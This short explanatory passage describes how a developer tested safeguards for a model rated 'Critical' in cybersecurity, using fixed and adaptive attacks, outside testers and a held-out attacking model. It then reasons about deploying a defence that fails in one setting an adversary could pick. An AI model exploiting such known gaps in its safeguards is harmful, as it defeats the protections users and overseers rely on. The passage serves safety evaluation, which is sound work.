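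Developers' frameworks usually base the required safeguards on what a model can do. OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity ability as "Critical", so its Preparedness Framework required safeguards even for internal use. The evidence in the system card includes a fixed set of attacks, attackers that adjust to the model's answers, and tests by outside organisations. For half of the fixed attacks, OpenAI used an attacking model that was not used in training, which reduces the risk that the defence was tuned to its own test. OpenAI also tested the model without the product's filters, so those results measure one layer of protection, not the failure rate users would see.

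To deploy the technique that wins nine settings out of ten, a developer with a 2% tolerance would have to show that the tenth setting makes up less than a ninth of use and give a reason to expect that to continue after launch. If an opponent could choose the tenth setting, usage records would not be enough, and the developer would need to keep the opponent out of that setting or lower the technique's failure rate there.
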